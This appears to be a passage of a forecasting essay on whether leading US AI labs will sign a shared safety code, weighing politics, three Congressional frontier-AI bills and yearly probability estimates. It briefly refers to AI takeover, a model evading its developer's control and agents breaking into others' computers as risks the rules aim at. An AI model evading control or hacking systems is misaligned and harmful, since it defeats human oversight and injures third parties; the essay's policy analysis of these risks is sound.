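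OpenAI, at least, seems willing to voice support for a shared code. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

A **change of government** could make a shared code more or less likely. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Donald Trump's term ends two years later. The present White House has put pressure on the labs. Its Super Intelligence Force set the 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A new president might drop the accord along with the rest of Trump's AI policy, or turn it into something stricter. A poll for *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Such backing would make it easier for the labs to agree on one, but would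 also make a law more likely.

The **number of leading labs** matters because a yes requires four of them to sign. If mergers and failures left only three in the United States, a yes would be impossible, but the hundredfold threshold is so generous that this would take a lot of consolidation. More labs would make it easier to find four willing to sign, but would also leave more competitors outside the code, so the four might decide that signing wasn't worth it.

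An **international agreement** would weaken the objection that an American code would let China catch up. More than 1,300 lab employees, by a later count from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. But in June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting advanced AI before 2030. A looser arrangement among allies seems more achievable. Forecasters gave a 49% chance that at least three members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, would form a new AI safety organisation before 2029. Such an organisation could publish rules for labs to adopt, but if each lab signed separately, as with the EU code, that would not be an agreement between the labs.

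Finally, **fast AI progress** could make the later dates moot. If AI can do most AI research by 2030, the period in which a code could prevent a takeover will mostly be over by 2035. That period could end with a takeover, a government taking direct control of the leading labs, or one lab getting so far ahead that it no longer needs its competitors' cooperation. It could also end because researchers find a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, which would leave the labs little reason to negotiate a code. In all these cases, the answer for 2045 would be the same as when that period ended.

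### Three bills in Congress

Congress might pass a law on frontier AI before the labs agree on a code. By early December 2026, it was discussing three substantial bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
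| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the labs | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Main condition | Models must meet government safety standards | Labs need approval before each release | Labs follow their own published frameworks, with no binding federal safety standards |

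Hashim and colleagues consider the **SAFE AI Act** the strongest. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close a gap in most of the labs' own frameworks. A developer would also be liable if its model did something unintended that harmed a third party, so a lab could owe damages if its agents broke into someone else's computers, even if nobody had told them to.

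The bill would also allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to require labs to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight too. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the development that worries several lab leaders most.

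Rep. Sara Jacobs explained the reasoning for the legislation in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, emphasised clear rules, an outside check on companies' work, and freedom for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards.

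Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would put into law a licensing system similar to one the Trump administration already runs. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the existing system de facto licensing and points out that the administration hasn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

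The **FRONTIER Act** would require the least of the labs, but it comes closest to the kind of code considered here. Lori Trahan introduced the original with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the revised version. The July text, as set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), counted a model "evading the control of its developer or user" as a possible cause of catastrophe if this could lead to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest would also need a government-licensed verifier with continuous access to their records. The verifier would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

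The July text had larger penalties than California's law, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A lab that released a model a month early without a required audit could owe $30 million. A lab that defied an emergency order to suspend a model could owe up to $10 million a day, or $300 million over a month.

All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have stopped states from adding new rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks.

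It is hard to say whether any of these bills will pass. In June, 167 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that the United States would make AI safety checks mandatory before 20 January 2029, the end of Trump's term. The bills, the autumn's warnings and the coming change in Congress have probably raised that figure since. But a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law, and the administration has so far preferred to work with the companies. Bernie Sanders has proposed a more radical bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Its main use may be to make the other bills look moderate.

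### Would a law replace a code?

A strong law could make a code unnecessary. If the government set the standards and tested the models, the labs would have less to gain from a second set of rules. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, and for compulsory independent audits. Such a law might prevent takeover better than any voluntary code, but the answer to the forecast question would still be no on the strict reading, because obeying the same law isn't an agreement.

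But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed, so if the president signed it on 1 July 2027, they would start in January 2029. In September 2026, Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. The labs would therefore have good reason to agree on interim rules. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but they wouldn't replace those rules, because they are for stopping a model that is already dangerous.

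None of the bills would clearly force the labs to sign a code with each other. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closest, because it required each large developer's framework to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches and best practices. If most of the industry accepted SAFA's standards, a lab might have to include them in its framework even if it hadn't joined. Labs would then have a good reason to join early, so they could influence the standards before having to follow them. Meta, for example, might prefer joining SAFA to following rules that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written without it.

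A moderate law would also make a code easier to sign. The labs could all trust licensed verifiers to audit them, and fines would make cheating less attractive. If CAISI limited how fast capabilities could grow, the labs' code would not need to include a legally dangerous promise to slow down.

The threat of a strict law may do more to bring about a shared code than the law itself would. Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If that is roughly the law Anthropic wants, the SAFE AI Act must worry it, and other labs are unlikely to be keener. A private code that already works would be their best argument against strict legislation. This makes 2027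 and 2028 unusually promising years for a code, and the years after a strict law passed much less promising.

### Estimates for each date

The estimates below are the author's own judgement. For the strict reading, the assumed chance of a code is 15% in 2027 and 12% a year in 2028 and 2029, while the threat of legislation is fresh and the labs still need each other. It then falls to 5% a year until 2035 and 3% a year until 2045. Each year also has a 6% chance that something rules out a code for good, such as a strict law, a takeover or too few labs.

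This gives 43% by 2035 and 49% by 2045. Without the events that rule out a code, the figures would be 49% and 62%. The ranges in the table come from lowering or raising every yearly chance of a code by half. They are wide because nobody has much evidence about those chances.

There is about a 75% chance that a judge who hadn't been told which reading to use would say yes for 1 January 2027. If the other 25% of such judges would accept only a strict code, the chance rises to 79% by the end of 2027, 86% by 2035 and 87% by 2045.

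| Deadline | Loose reading | Assumption | Strict reading | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 90–95% | A judge accepts the EU code or the White House accord | Under 1% | No lab has a text ready to sign |
| 31 December 2027 | 91–96% | A new code might persuade a few doubters | 8–22% | SAFA launches, recruits a fourth leading lab and adopts firm rules quickly |
| Start of 2035 | 94–97% | Existing texts still count, and a strict code may have followed | 25–55% | The best opportunities come before 2030 |
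| Start of 2045 | 95–97% | The same, with slightly more time for a strict code | 30–65% | By 2035, the labs have usually either agreed or lost the chance |
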